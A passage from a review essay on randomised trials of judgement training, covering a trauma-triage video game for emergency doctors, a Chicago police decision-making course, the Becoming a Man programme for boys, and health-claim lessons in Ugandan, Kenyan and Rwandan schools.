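A large trial published in April 2026 measured decisions about real patients, but it tested a different kind of training. HealthDay's *Video Game Training May Improve Guideline-Concordant Trauma Triage* (2026) reports that Deepika Mohan and colleagues randomly assigned 800 American emergency doctors to play a video game or receive their usual education. The doctors worked at hospitals without trauma centres and had to decide which injured patients to transfer to one. They played the game for two hours at first, then for 20 minutes each quarter. The researchers then used the records of 41,073 injured patients aged 65 or over to examine the doctors' decisions during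 the following year.

*An Educational Video Game in Trauma Triage at Nontrauma Centers* (2025) explains that doctors often decide by how closely a patient fits their mental picture of a severe injury. The game was meant to correct that picture through stories about patients, in which characters gave feedback on the player's decisions. The game is closer to the Brazilian exercise than to the McMaster seminar because doctors learned to distinguish severe injuries from minor ones.

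According to ReachMD, a medical education outlet, doctors who had played the game failed to send 49% of severely injured patients to a trauma centre ("undertriage"), compared with 57% for the other doctors. Unnecessary transfers did not increase significantly, so the game does not seem to have just made doctors send everyone. Checking for unnecessary transfers serves the same purpose as the effective drug in the Spanish classroom trial.

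This trial is much better evidence of a change at work than any result from written cases, because the doctors were treating their own patients over a year, with no exam question to remind them of the lesson. The game was designed to change fast, automatic thinking, which Kahneman doubted training could do. However, the trial measured only the doctors' decisions, so it cannot show whether their first impressions improved or they followed the guidelines more carefully.

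Deaths and hospital readmissions within 30 days did not differ significantly, but the better decisions may still have helped patients. If a transfer lowers a severely injured patient's risk of death by 5 percentage points, transferring an extra 8% of such patients would lower their overall death rate by only 0.4 points. A difference that small could easily go undetected even in a trial of this size.

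## Teaching police officers and teenagers to consider other readings of a situation

The trauma trial measured whether a lesson changed what doctors did with their own patients. Researchers in Chicago have tested lessons for police officers and teenage boys in a similar way, using official records of uses of force, arrests, school attendance and returns to detention. They did not call either programme training in AOT, but both gave people practice in doubting a first interpretation and looking for others, as AOT does. The programmes also taught people to calm down, which is not part of AOT and makes it harder to tell what worked.

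### Sixteen hours of second interpretations

Suppose a police officer sees a teenager throw a bottle into the street and shouts at him to stop, but the teenager runs. The officer may decide that the teenager has done something worse than littering, chase him and arrest him for obstruction, when he ran only because he was scared. In *A Cognitive View of Policing* (*Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2025), Dube, MacArthur and Shah argue that the demands of police work can push officers to such conclusions before they consider other explanations.

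Situational Decision-making, a course written for the Chicago Police Department, had four sessions of four hours each. The sessions were usually several weeks apart so officers could try out the ideas at work and discuss them next time. Each session was meant to have 16 officers and four trainers.

Officers first discussed what makes them angry, such as people who talk back or refuse to show identification, and practised breathing exercises while listening to recordings of frightening radio calls. They then learned about seven "thinking traps", including assuming the worst, taking other people's behaviour personally, and confirmation bias. In an exercise called "camera view", they described a scene using only what a camera could record, such as a man walking away, and left out interpretations, such as that he was being disrespectful.

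They also watched videos of ambiguous incidents and wrote down their own explanations before debating them as a group, much as decision hygiene recommends. Finally, they worked through about 12 scenes in a simulator, where life-sized people on a screen responded to what the officers said. After each scene, trainers asked what the officer had thought was happening, what the evidence was, and what else could explain it. About 60% of the scenes were threatening, so the course did not simply teach officers that most people are harmless.

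### Fewer uses of force, for a few months

Dube and colleagues randomly assigned 1,059 of 2,070 officers to the course, according to the 2023 working-paper version of the article. The others took different police courses. About 86% of the officers assigned to the course completed at least three of the four sessions, but the results compare everyone assigned to it with everyone else.

Over the next four months, untrained officers used non-lethal force 38 times a month per 1,000 officers, while trained officers used it about 29 times, or 23% less. Trained officers also made 23% fewer "discretionary" arrests (28, compared with 37), on charges such as disorderly conduct or disobeying an officer. The researchers had picked out these charges in advance because irritation often plays a part in such arrests. Trained officers took an average of 0.6 days a month off for injuries, compared with 1.2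 for untrained officers.

The evidence is borderline for both force (p = 0.051) and discretionary arrests (p = 0.048). The margin of error for force runs from no change to a fall of about 47%. Because force is fairly rare, the 23% reduction comes to only about 38 fewer incidents among all the trained officers over four months.

The injury result is much less likely to be due to chance (p = 0.001), but the researchers had not planned to examine injuries. They also counted days off instead of injuries, so a few long absences could strongly affect the result. The financial case for the course depends on this result. Dube and colleagues estimate that fewer days off saved $1,062 per trained officer, compared with a cost of $807 to $864.

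The table shows how the differences between trained and untrained officers changed over a year. Negative numbers mean that trained officers had fewer.

| Difference per month | Months 1–4 | Months 5–8 | Months 9–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses of non-lethal force per 1,000 officers | −9.0 | 0.0 | −4.6 |
| Discretionary arrests per 1,000 officers | −8.4 | −9.2 | +0.5 |
| Days off for injury per officer | −0.58 | −0.10 | +0.33 |

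The effect on injuries clearly faded after four months. The estimates for force and discretionary arrests are too imprecise to rule out a constant effect all year, or to show when it ended. Averaged over the whole year, force fell by 12% and discretionary arrests by 18%. J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomised trials, summarises the published article in *A Cognitive Training to Improve Police Decision-Making* (2025), which gives the same four-month figures and suggests refresher courses.

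### Fewer arrests or better decisions

Police records show what officers did, but not whether they were right to do it. A course that made officers timid would also reduce arrests and the use of force. Dube and colleagues checked for this by combining traffic stops, gun recoveries, citations and other work into an index of activity, which did not fall.

However, arrests outside the discretionary category also fell, which the index does not show. The figures imply that trained officers made about 234 fewer of these arrests a month per 1,000 officers, a fall of 9%, compared with only eight or nine fewer discretionary arrests. Some of the 234 may have been unnecessary too, but this category includes arrests for serious crimes, and the trial cannot show which arrests the officers were right to avoid.

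Nearly all of the fall was in arrests of Black people, which dropped by 11% overall, while arrests of other people did not clearly change. The course included little about race. The researchers suggest that officers who think more carefully rely less on stereotypes, which is plausible, but they did not test this directly.

Officers' decisions in three simulator scenes about four months after the course are better evidence that the training did not make them timid. Trained officers were more likely than untrained ones to shoot people who posed a direct and deadly threat, and no more likely to shoot anyone else. But the trained officers had practised in the simulator during the course. Also, one of the people not counted as a direct threat was a man holding a gun to his wife's head, and holding fire was not obviously the better decision in his case.

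### Thirty seconds to get the ball

The Chicago non-profit Youth Guidance developed the Becoming a Man programme for boys in poor neighbourhoods. In the first activity, the boys form pairs, and one boy in each pair has 30 seconds to get a ball the other is holding. Almost all of them try to force the other boy's fist open.

The group leader then points out that nobody asked for the ball. The boys usually reply that their partner would have refused or thought they were weak, though they had acted on this guess without testing it. When the leader asks the partners what they would have done, they typically say they would have handed the ball over, because "it's just a stupid ball".

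The programme's leaders want boys to work out whether a situation calls for fighting back. They do not teach that fighting is always wrong, because a boy who never fights back in a dangerous neighbourhood may become a target. But a boy who is ready to fight back gets into trouble at school when a teacher tells him to sit down and he treats it as a challenge to his reputation. The leaders report that a few boys stood up for themselves more often after the programme.

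*Thinking, Fast and Slow* (Heller, Shah and colleagues, 2017), an article named after Kahneman's book, reports two randomised trials of the programme. The first included 2,740 boys in 18 schools during 2009–10. Some were offered up to 27 weekly one-hour sessions during the school day, after-school sports whose coaches had learned parts of the programme, or both. The second trial included 2,064 boys in nine schools and offered up to 45 sessions over two years (2013–15).

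### Arrests fell while the sessions lasted

In the first trial, taking part reduced total arrests by 28% and violent-crime arrests by 45% during the programme year. In the second year of the second trial, the reductions were 35% and 50%. Some of the separate estimates are imprecise, but the two trials' results are close, and the pooled reductions in total and violent-crime arrests are unlikely to be due to chance.

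Fewer arrests could mean that boys committed fewer crimes or that they had learned to get on better with the police. In the working-paper version, Heller and colleagues report that arrests for disorderly conduct and disobeying an officer did not change. Better manners towards the police should have reduced those charges most, so this is decent evidence that behaviour changed in other ways.

In the first trial, the fall in arrests did not last beyond the programme year. The researchers had no later arrest data for the second trial. Schooling improved for longer. An index of grades, attendance and enrolment rose by 0.14 standard deviations during the first trial and was 0.19 higher the following year. In the second trial, the index did not clearly change in the first year but rose by about 0.10 in the second year.

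Participants in the first trial also seem to have graduated more often, though the size of the gain depends on how one counts boys who moved to other school districts. If they count as dropouts, graduation rose by 6 percentage points from 47%, which could be chance. If they count as graduates, it rose by nearly 9 points from 59%, which is less likely to be chance. Neither result shows that the habit of thinking lasted, because a boy who gets through one year without being expelled may stay on course to graduate even if he has forgotten the lesson.

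### Two sessions a day in detention

The third trial took place in Chicago's juvenile detention centre, which holds boys after arrest, usually for three or four weeks. Half of its units introduced a package of reforms. Boys in these units attended two group sessions a day, during time they had previously spent mostly watching television. They learned to "stop, look, and listen", practised taking the "camera view", and wrote a report on their thinking whenever they were confined alone to their cell for misbehaviour. The reformed units also rewarded good behaviour with tokens and required staff to have more education.

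Heller and colleagues followed 2,693 admissions for 18 months. The boys had been arrested eight times on average. Random assignment did not always decide where a boy lived, because staff sometimes had to move boys for safety or other reasons. About 40% of those assigned to a reformed unit spent time in one, compared with 14% of the others. To estimate the effect of living there, the researchers divided the effect of assignment by this difference:

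effect of taking part = effect of assignment ÷ difference in the share taking part

Assignment reduced the share of boys who returned to detention within 18 months by about 4 percentage points. Dividing by 0.25, the share of boys whose placement depended on the random draw, gives a reduction of 16 points, or 21%, for those boys. This method assumes that assignment did not affect boys whose placement it did not change.

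The school results use the same method, since only about half of the boys who were offered a place attended any sessions. A school that offered the programme to everyone should therefore expect roughly half the reported fall in arrests per boy offered a place. The police figures don't need this adjustment because they already include officers who missed the course.

Two months after release, boys from the reformed units were 13 percentage points less likely to have returned to detention, and the gap grew by only 3 points over the next 16 months. The lesson may have helped mainly in the first weeks at home, but the early gains were still present at 18 months.

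### Taking the programmes elsewhere

The first school trial expanded Becoming a Man, which had previously run in only one Chicago high school and a few elementary schools. The second trial offered more places per school and included boys at lower risk. Its results were similar, which is a good sign that the programme did not depend on a few unusual schools.

Becoming a Man may be harder to expand further. Bhatt, Guryan and colleagues (2021), three of whom worked on the original trials, argue in *Scope Challenges to Social Impact* that a programme can change many of a person's decisions by changing how that person thinks, but that this approach can make it hard to reach large numbers of people. Becoming a Man needs adults who can work intensively with small groups. Youth Guidance looked for counsellors who could keep boys engaged, and often hired them from neighbourhoods similar to the boys'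 own. The organisation may run short of such people as the programme grows.

*Transporting an Evidence-based Youth Development Program to a New Country* describes how a British charity brought the programme to three south London secondary schools in 2020, for pupils aged 12 to 15. The results are much less informative than those of the Chicago trials. According to *Promoting Positive Youth Development with Adolescent Boys in UK Schools*, delivery problems meant that pupils were fully taught only the first four of the programme's core values. Most of the evidence on pupils' social and emotional development came from case studies of 11 boys. Many of them seemed to handle anger better, but without a comparison group, the case studies cannot show that the programme was responsible or that it would reduce violence.

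J-PAL reports that an Ohio task force recommended the police course for the whole state in 2024 and that the state's police training commission unanimously approved the recommendation. The trial behind that decision covered one city and found its clearest effects in the first four months, so measuring the results again in Ohio would be useful.

### Slower boys and faster officers

Heller and colleagues think Becoming a Man works by getting boys to pause and question their automatic reading of a situation. They tested this with 490 boys from the second trial. Each boy received $10 and heard over a walkie-talkie that another pupil had taken $6 of it. He could take money from the other pupil in return. The researchers invented the other pupil because the school authorities worried that a real game would start fights.

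When boys could answer immediately, those in the comparison group took about 1.1 seconds. Taking part in the programme raised that time by about 80%, to roughly two seconds. When the researchers made every boy wait 30 seconds first, the difference was about half as large, as one would expect if the programme had taught boys to pause without being told.

But boys who had been in the programme did not take less money. Heller and colleagues had not predicted that they would, because a boy who thinks it over may still decide to retaliate. The result is consistent with what the programme teaches, but the experiment showed only that the boys paused for longer, not that pausing led them to better decisions.

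The researchers also estimated how much of the fall in arrests the pause could explain. They multiplied the programme's effect on decision time (0.33, on a logarithmic scale) by the link between decision time and arrests among boys in the comparison group (−0.17). They then divided by the programme's total effect on arrests, which was also −0.17:

0.33 × (−0.17) ÷ (−0.17) = 0.33

By this estimate, pausing explains about a third of the effect. The evidence for this is weak, because the link between decision time and arrests could be due to chance. Even if the link is real, boys who answer slowly may stay out of trouble for some other reason.

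The police trial tested more directly whether officers looked for other interpretations. In one test, officers watched a driver jump out of his car during a traffic stop and run to open a rear door. Small details showed that he was near a hospital. Trained officers did not list more explanations than untrained ones, but they were more likely to suggest that he needed help (about 64% compared with 58%).

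In another test, officers looked at photographs of people who might be committing a crime, such as someone reaching through a car window. Trained officers remembered slightly more details that supported the interpretation they had rejected than untrained officers did, a difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation. Both groups remembered about the same number of details that supported the interpretation they had chosen. Perkins's reasoning course changed students' arguments in a similar way.

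Dube and colleagues had expected trained officers to take longer over the photographs, but the officers decided slightly faster (p = 0.051). The researchers suggest that these officers had already thought of both interpretations while looking at the picture, and add that the course had told them to make the most of their time, not to slow down. The explanation is reasonable, but the researchers came up with it after seeing the result. If a slower decision supports the theory in boys and a faster one supports it in police officers, decision time is a poor test of the theory. The details that officers remembered are better evidence because they show what the officers considered.

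### Adult attention, time off the street and group support

Becoming a Man also gave boys regular meetings with an interested adult and about eight other boys. Contact with either the adult or the group could reduce arrests without changing how the boys interpret situations.

Heller and colleagues looked for such effects in a school survey. Boys who had taken part in the programme were not clearly more likely to say that they had an adult at school to talk to, and did not clearly score higher on social skills, persistence or belief in the value of school. However, fewer than half of the boys answered the survey, and it took place a year after the programme, so it could easily have missed the effect of a counsellor whom boys saw weekly during the programme. The researchers also cite a trial of the mentoring charity Big Brothers Big Sisters, which found no detectable effect on how often boys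 from ethnic minorities hit people. That makes a simple mentoring effect less likely, but the trial included only 326 such boys.

The timing of the results does not make clear why the programs worked. Arrests fell only while the school sessions continued, which is easier to explain by adult attention or group support than by a lasting habit of thought. But in the detention trial, the benefit appeared after the boys had left the staff and the group. The better-educated staff might still have influenced them in other ways.

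Time off the street is a weaker explanation. The main school sessions were held during the school day, and the sports sessions cannot account for the fall in violence. In the first trial, the offer of a place lowered the share of boys arrested for a violent crime on days without after-school sports from 9.4% to about 7.2%. On days with sports, the share fell from 4.6% to about 4.0%, which could be due to chance. In the second trial, attendance at sports dropped by about 80% after the first year, while the effect on violent-crime arrests grew. Boys who became more engaged with school may still have spent less time in places where they might get arrested.

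A fairer test of the thinking exercises would give the comparison group the same counsellors and number of group meetings, but without the exercises. The police trial came closer to this because officers in the comparison group took other courses for a similar number of hours, so time away from patrol cannot explain the difference between the groups. But the other courses may have involved less discussion with colleagues, and they did not include the same breathing exercises. An officer who stays calm may use less force even if he never thinks of a second explanation.

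## Who is taught and who gains

Becoming a Man was unusual in reaching boys from poor neighbourhoods. Forecasters needed a bachelor's degree to enter the geopolitical tournament, and the students who played the detective game at HEC Paris were already in graduate school. If training improves judgement, teaching mostly well-educated people could widen the gap between them and everyone else. The gap could also widen if everyone took the same lesson but some people learned much more from it.

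### Access and response

A group's average gain depends on both how many of its members take the lesson and how much those members learn:

average gain = share taught × average gain of those taught

In an invented example, schools teach 60% of a richer group and 20% of a poorer one, and the lesson raises the scores of those taught by 0.35 standard deviations in the richer group and 0.15 in the poorer. The richer group's average rises by 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.21 and the poorer group's by 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03, so the gap grows by 0.18 standard deviations.

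If schools taught everyone, the richer group's average would rise by 0.35 and the poorer group's by 0.15. Both groups would be better off than under unequal access, but the gap between them would grow by 0.20. Teaching the whole poorer group while leaving the richer group at 60% would widen the gap by only 0.06. If a better lesson raised poorer pupils' gain from 0.15 to 0.25, teaching everyone would widen the gap by 0.10.

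Randomised trials mostly measure how much people gain from training. They can't show who would normally get it, because the researchers decide who does. They also show only how people like those enrolled respond, and many trials of bias training enrolled university students, professionals or volunteers.

### Support for teaching it, and where pupils start

Lack of public support does not seem to be what keeps such teaching out of American schools. *Youth, parent, and teacher perspectives on intellectual humility*, a Brookings Institution report by Porter and Valant (2026), describes national surveys of 1,000 young people, 1,000 parents and 1,007 teachers. Half of the respondents saw the term "intellectual humility" and half saw "open-mindedness". On a scale from 1 to 7, young people rated the importance of developing the quality they were shown at 5.7 on average, parents at 6.0 and teachers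 at 6.3. Parents with a degree gave especially high ratings, but support was high in every group.

High ratings are easy to give, and the surveys did not measure which pupils receive such teaching. But the teachers' preferred method would help with access. When asked how schools should provide this teaching, 73% chose training all teachers over options such as an optional debate club, which reaches only the pupils who join.

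Pupils also seem better prepared to learn AOT than one might expect. Emlen Metz, Baelen and Yu (2020), in *Actively open-minded thinking in American adolescents*, followed 1,551 pupils at eight varied schools, including public, private and charter schools, for 18 months as they moved from middle school to high school. They used questionnaires, interviews, teachers' reports and nominations by classmates, and found that a large majority of pupils valued AOT and were capable of it.

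Pupils with better marks tended to score higher on AOT, but their scores did not grow faster. Scores tended to grow faster among pupils who loved reading, were interested in school or had open-minded friends. These are only correlations. A large majority overall could also hide big differences between schools.

Pupils' AOT scores were also not very stable. Scores taken six months apart correlated at between 0.27 and 0.59, depending on the measure, so the first score accounted for only about 7% to 35% of the variation in the second. A school that used a single test to choose pupils for extra teaching would often choose the wrong ones.

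### Judging health claims in East Africa

The most detailed evidence on who gains comes from Uganda, Kenya and Rwanda, where the Informed Health Choices project taught pupils to judge claims about what helps or harms health. *Effects of the Informed Health Choices primary school intervention on the ability* (Nsangi, Semakula and colleagues, 2020) reports on Ugandan children aged 10 to 12, who learned 12 ideas from a comic book. They learned, for example, that one person's experience is weak evidence that a treatment works, that an old or expensive treatment is not necessarily a good one, and that a fair comparison needs similar groups with enough people in them.

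These lessons are narrower than AOT. They give pupils specific reasons to doubt what other people tell them, but do not teach them to look for evidence against their own favourite answers.

Nsangi and colleagues drew a random sample from 2,029 eligible schools and randomly split 120 that agreed to take part into two groups. Sixty schools received textbooks, a two-day workshop for teachers and nine 80-minute lessons. The other 60 taught as usual. Assigning whole schools made pupils who took the lessons less likely to pass them on to the comparison group.

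At the end of term, 69% of children in the taught schools passed a 24-question multiple-choice test, compared with 27% in the other schools. A year later, the shares were 80% and 52%. The gap had narrowed because the untaught children improved more, and the researchers could not explain why. They report the later gap as 39.5 percentage points, which they converted from a statistical model. The plain difference of 29 points is a better guide to how many more children passed.

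After a year, the standardised effect on average scores was about 0.9 by the usual calculation, far above the pooled effect in trials of teaching students about biases. However, the researchers wrote the test themselves to cover the ideas in the lessons. Also, only 62% of enrolled children in taught schools and 45% in the other schools took the second test. Under the researchers' most pessimistic assumption about the missing children, the taught schools' average would still have been 6 points higher.

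### Ten lessons for older pupils

The project then tried a cheaper version in secondary schools, with ten 40-minute lessons on nine ideas. Teachers attended a two- or three-day workshop and taught from digital materials. *Effects of the informed health choices secondary school intervention after 1 year* (Chesire, Mugisha and colleagues, 2024) combined three trials with 244 schools and 11,344 students. Students passed if they answered at least nine of 18 questions correctly, and about 11% would pass by guessing.

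The detailed results are in separate reports for each country. For Rwanda, *Effects of the Informed Health Choices secondary school intervention on the ability* (Mugisha, Nyirazinyoye and colleagues, 2023) covers the end of term, and *What is the effect of the Informed Health Choices secondary school intervention* covers the following year. For Kenya, the report is *Effects of the Informed Health Choices secondary school intervention on the ability* (Chesire, Kaseje and colleagues, 2025), and for Uganda it is *One-year follow-up effects of the informed health choices secondary school intervention* (Ssenyonga, Oxman and colleagues, 2025). The gaps in the table are in percentage points and are adjusted for differences between schools.

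| Country | Taught students who passed, end of term | Gap over untaught students | Taught students who passed, a year later | Gap over untaught students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 62% | 27 | 53% | 21 |
| Rwanda | 58% | 37 | 51% | 32 |
| Uganda | 55% | 33 | 53% | 22 |

Across all three countries, the adjusted gap between taught and untaught students fell from 33 points to 26 over a year, so about 77% of the effect remained. Chesire and colleagues put retention at 88%, but they calculated it from the taught students' pass rates alone, after subtracting the share who would pass by guessing. Their figure therefore leaves out the untaught students' slight improvement.

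Students at the same school had similar results, so the 8,298 who took the later test provided only about as much information as 1,324 independently chosen students. That is still plenty to show that the lessons worked on average, but the missing students matter more when judging who gains. In Kenya, those who missed the later test had scored about 5% lower on the first one, and Chesire and colleagues suspect that many had changed schools or dropped out. We therefore learn least from the follow-up about some of the students most likely to be struggling.

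### Weak readers and a test in English

Language is the clearest source of uneven results. Both tests were in English and began with a few questions that measured how well pupils could read it. The table shows the share of pupils who passed.

| English reading skill | Uganda primary, a year later: untaught | Taught | Rwanda secondary, end of term: untaught | Taught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below basic | 37% | 59% | 10% | 33% |
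| Basic | 57% | 81% | 21% | 69% |
| Advanced | 60% | 91% | 34% | 82% |

Weak readers gained in both countries, but the best readers gained more. In Rwanda, the lessons raised the pass rate by 23 points among students with less than basic English, who made up 43% of those tested, and by about 48 points among the others.

The gap between the weakest and best readers looks much wider when the standard is mastery rather than a pass. Nsangi and colleagues defined mastery as answering at least 20 of the 24 questions correctly. Among untaught Ugandan children, 3% of the weakest readers and 5% of the best reached that level, compared with 10% and 45% among taught children. A school that reported only pass rates would miss most of this difference.

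This is strong evidence that weak readers' scores rose less, but weaker evidence that they learned less. Rwandan students with poor English who had not been taught the lessons passed about as often as they would have by guessing, which suggests that many could not understand the questions. A student might have understood the lessons, where teachers sometimes used the local language, but been unable to show it on the test. Mugisha and colleagues acknowledge that the written test may explain part of the difference.

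Researchers also measured reading only after the lessons, which may have improved it. In Uganda, 39% of taught children were below the basic reading level at the end of term, compared with 49% of untaught children. If the lessons moved some children into a higher reading group, the taught and untaught children within each group were not fully comparable. A better trial would measure reading beforehand and give some pupils the final test aloud in their own language.

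### Prior knowledge and room to improve

Students who already did well at school seemed to gain more. Chesire and colleagues compared effects using odds, the number of students who pass for each one who fails. At the end of term, the lessons multiplied the odds of passing by a factor about 1.6 times as large for students with moderate or high exam marks as for those with low marks. After a year the figure was 1.2, which could be due to chance. Exam marks reflect English, ability and home circumstances as well as knowledge, so this only weakly supports the idea that prior knowledge helps.

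Other programmes had different results. Fan's critical thinking programme in China seemed to help poorer pupils more, and higher-ability forecasters did not consistently gain more from the tournament's lesson.

Whether the lessons helped students in weak and strong schools equally depends on how the effect is measured. In Rwanda's low-performing schools, 7% of untaught students and 42% of taught students passed. In high-performing schools, 35% and 78% did. The odds of passing rose about ninefold in the low-performing schools and nearly sevenfold in the high-performing ones, and Mugisha and colleagues describe the effects as similar. But the gap in pass rates was 27 points without the lessons and 36 points with them. Percentage points are more useful to a ministry that wants to know how many more students can judge a health claim.

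People who start with low scores also have more room to improve. This could explain why Rwanda had the largest gains, since its untaught students averaged 34% on the test, almost exactly what guessing would produce. On one pair of questions, about whether a claim needs a comparison to support it, only 4.5% of the untaught students answered both correctly. Guessing would produce 11%, so they seem to have started with the wrong idea. Among taught students, 40% got both right.

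However, the support for this explanation is weak. Three countries are too few to establish a pattern, and they differed in other ways. For example, all the Rwandan schools used projectors, while many schools in the other countries had only blackboards. Within Rwanda, the weakest readers had the most room to improve but gained the least.

Boys gained more than girls, both at the end of term and a year later. Chesire and colleagues had not planned this comparison, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001 after a year). They suggest, but did not test, that families may place less value on girls' education, that teachers may treat girls differently, or that girls face more restrictions in adolescence.

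### Teachers, time and equipment

Many teachers did not know the material before the workshop. In Rwanda, 48% of the teachers in the comparison schools passed the students' test, and 5% reached mastery. Among trained teachers, 98% passed and 76% reached mastery. Mugisha and colleagues think the workshop was probably essential, which is plausible because teachers can hardly explain ideas they don't understand.

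Every class that took the lessons had a trained teacher, so the trials cannot show how much the teachers' workshop added. There is strong evidence that teachers needed preparation, but only indirect evidence that better preparation makes students learn more. *Process Evaluation of Teaching Critical Thinking About Health Using the Informed Health* reports that support from education officials and school managers also made the lessons easier to deliver in Kenya. Head teachers there had picked teachers who were willing to take part, so less willing teachers might get worse results.

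Teachers also often needed more than the planned 40 minutes, and sometimes as much as two hours. The primary course lasted about 12 hours and had a larger effect than the secondary course, which was meant to take about seven. But the primary pupils were younger and had their own textbooks and exercise books, so the comparison is only weak evidence that more time helps.

The evidence on class size is better. After a year, the lessons had a smaller effect in larger classes, and the difference was unlikely to be chance (p = 0.002). The published estimate implies that adding 30 students to a class would reduce the lessons' effect on the odds of passing by roughly a quarter. But class sizes were not assigned at random, and schools with crowded classes may have had other difficulties that explain the smaller effect.

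These practical problems also affect who is taught. Printed textbooks made the primary course expensive to expand, which is one reason the secondary materials were digital. But the Rwandan trial accepted only schools with computers, internet access, more than 100 students and more than ten teachers, and it excluded schools that were hard to reach. The schools with the fewest resources therefore could not take part. For *Informed health choices intervention to teach primary school children in low-income countries*, Nsangi, Semakula and colleagues (2019) interviewed teachers, parents, children and officials in Uganda and identified the lessons' absence from the national curriculum as the main barrier.

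### When questioning adults has a cost

A student may understand a lesson but avoid using it because adults dislike being questioned. In the secondary trials, 77% of taught students said they had challenged a teacher because of the lessons, and 82% said they had challenged a parent or another adult at home. Between 14% and 20% of students, depending on the country, said challenging people had been a bad experience. Among teachers, 84% said students had challenged them, and 10% had found this unpleasant.

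These figures suggest that most students felt able to speak up, but the data came only from taught schools, so we do not know how often students challenge adults without the lessons. In *Development of a framework of potential adverse effects of interventions to improve*, Oxman, Chesire and colleagues (2025) list conflict and greater inequality among the possible harms of such lessons. They note that only one of 35 earlier quantitative reports on this kind of teaching had assessed a possible harm. In the Ugandan primary trial, parents and teachers worried that children would undermine adults' authority. They reported children challenging adults, but no actual conflicts.

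*Developing intellectual humility in middle and high school students* (Porter and Valant, 2026) describes a study of 11- to 13-year-olds in which classrooms focused on learning made pupils more intellectually humble. In classrooms that emphasised brilliance, pupils feared that admitting confusion would harm them socially or academically. Porter and Valant also warn that some American states' limits on discussing controversial issues may make intellectual humility harder to teach.

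The risks of questioning authority could plausibly stop some pupils from using what they have learned, but there is little direct evidence. None of these studies compared the same lesson in settings where questioning authority was safe and settings where it was risky. Such a trial would need to measure what pupils say to adults, because a private multiple-choice test carries none of the risk.

### Did pupils make different health choices?

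A year after the secondary lessons, ten randomly chosen students at each school described a health claim they had heard in the past week. They had to identify the recommended action, its supposed effect and the basis for the claim, and then judge whether it was reliable. The researchers did not observe students' health choices directly, but they came closer to doing so than most studies of classroom teaching.

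About 23% of the taught students got through all these steps correctly, compared with 12% of the untaught students. This is good evidence of transfer to everyday life, because the students had to supply their own examples. Still, more than three quarters of the taught students failed at some point.

The students then said whether they would follow the advice and why. Taught students mentioned the claim's reliability more often (42% compared with 34%) and their own experience less often (84% compared with 90%). Both differences are in the intended direction, but either could be due to chance. Chesire and colleagues found no clear difference in any of the reasons they examined.

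Most students who took the lessons said they had used them at least a little, but those who liked the course might have said so out of politeness. More worryingly, half of the teachers reported seeing students rely on false claims that the lessons had used as examples of what *not* to believe. The students may have remembered the claims but forgotten that they were false.

The younger Ugandan children became less certain about the claims they heard. A year later, 45% were "very sure" that the last claim they had heard was true or did not know how to decide, compared with 56% of untaught children. But the taught children were not clearly more likely to have thought about what the claim was based on, and they knew no more about the advantages and disadvantages of the last treatment they had used. Children of that age seldom choose their own treatments. Nsangi and colleagues say a single course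 is unlikely to have large long-term effects on decisions or health, and recommend teaching the same ideas again in later school years.

### When disadvantaged pupils gain

People with fewer advantages do not always gain less. In Malawi, Kim and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned one year of financial support to girls at secondary school, which reduced absence and dropout. Four years later, they tested how consistently the young women made choices about risk and about receiving money now or later.

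Someone who picks basket A when basket B is cheaper, and then picks B when A is cheaper, can't be following one stable set of preferences. Women who had received support to help them stay at school made more consistent choices than those who had not. The programme did not teach them about bias or open-mindedness, so the result suggests that better access to ordinary education can improve some kinds of decision.

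However, a person can be consistent and still have poor judgement, for example by always underestimating a risk. The trial also did not compare these girls with richer pupils, so it cannot show whether the support narrowed any gap between them.

Philosophy for Children, a programme in which teachers lead discussions of open questions, once seemed to help poorer pupils more than others. In an English trial with 48 primary schools, published in 2015, pupils in the programme made about two months' more progress in reading than the comparison group. Pupils poor enough to receive free school meals gained about four months. Nsangi and colleagues contrast this trial and other British studies, in which thinking lessons improved school results, with Uganda, where exam marks hardly changed.

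A later trial with nearly 200 English schools found no effect on reading for poorer pupils or for pupils overall. Teachers may have delivered the programme less well on a larger scale, or the first result may have been partly due to chance. Results for subgroups are especially uncertain because they rely on fewer pupils. If poorer pupils make up a quarter of a trial, the margin of error for them can be up to twice as large as for the whole sample.

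Neither English result is strong evidence about judgement, since a pupil could learn to weigh objections without reading any better. But the larger trial removes the best evidence that this programme helps poorer pupils catch up at school. The larger gains for poorer pupils in Fan's Chinese programme also call for caution, because no second trial has confirmed them yet.

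## When training carries over, and when changing the procedure does more

The English philosophy programme seemed to help poorer pupils in one trial but did not improve their reading in the next. Lessons in judgement have had equally uneven results, and comparing them suggests what a lesson needs for people to use it outside class.

### Eleven results side by side

In the table, a "near" test resembles what people practised and a "far" one does not.

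| Lesson | Teaching time | Practice with feedback | Test | Did people know it was a test? | Delay | Comparison group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting lesson | Under 1 hour | Quizzes, then scores on real forecasts | Fairly near: world events | Yes | 8 months or more | Random, no lesson | Brier scores 6–12% better |
| Detective game, bias questions | About 1 hour | Yes | Near | Yes | 8 weeks | Random, training film | Bias down 35%, against about 20% |
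| Detective game, racing case | 80–100 minutes | Yes | Far: business case | Not of bias | Up to 7 weeks | Classmates who trained later, on dates they chose | 59% chose wrongly, against 72% |
| Statistics course, telephone survey | One term | Coursework | Fairly far: sport | No | None | Random, surveyed before the course | Better on two questions of four |
| Italian video on biases | 19 minutes | Little | Far: science posts | Yes | None | Random classes | No clear effect |
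| Spanish session on causal illusions | 90 minutes | Yes | Near: a useless drug | Probably | 6 months | Other classes, not random at 6 months | Effect of about 0.9, then 0.5 |
| McMaster seminar on diagnostic bias | 90 minutes | Practice cases | Near: exam cases | Of knowledge, not of bias | Over 3 weeks | Other student intakes, not random | No clear effect |
| Brazilian exercise on similar diseases | 2 hours | Yes | Near: new cases | Yes, but not of its purpose | 1 week | Random, other diseases | 0.40 points a case, against 0.24, after a misleading case |
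| Trauma game | 2 hours, then 20 minutes a quarter | Yes | Same decision, real patients | No exam | 1 year | Random, usual education | 49% of severe cases not transferred, against 57% |
| Chicago police course | 16 hours | Yes | Same job, real incidents | No exam | 4 months | Random, other courses | 23% less force (borderline) |
| Becoming a Man, first trial | Up to 27 hours | Group exercises | Life outside the group | No exam | During the programme | Random, no place offered | 28% fewer arrests |

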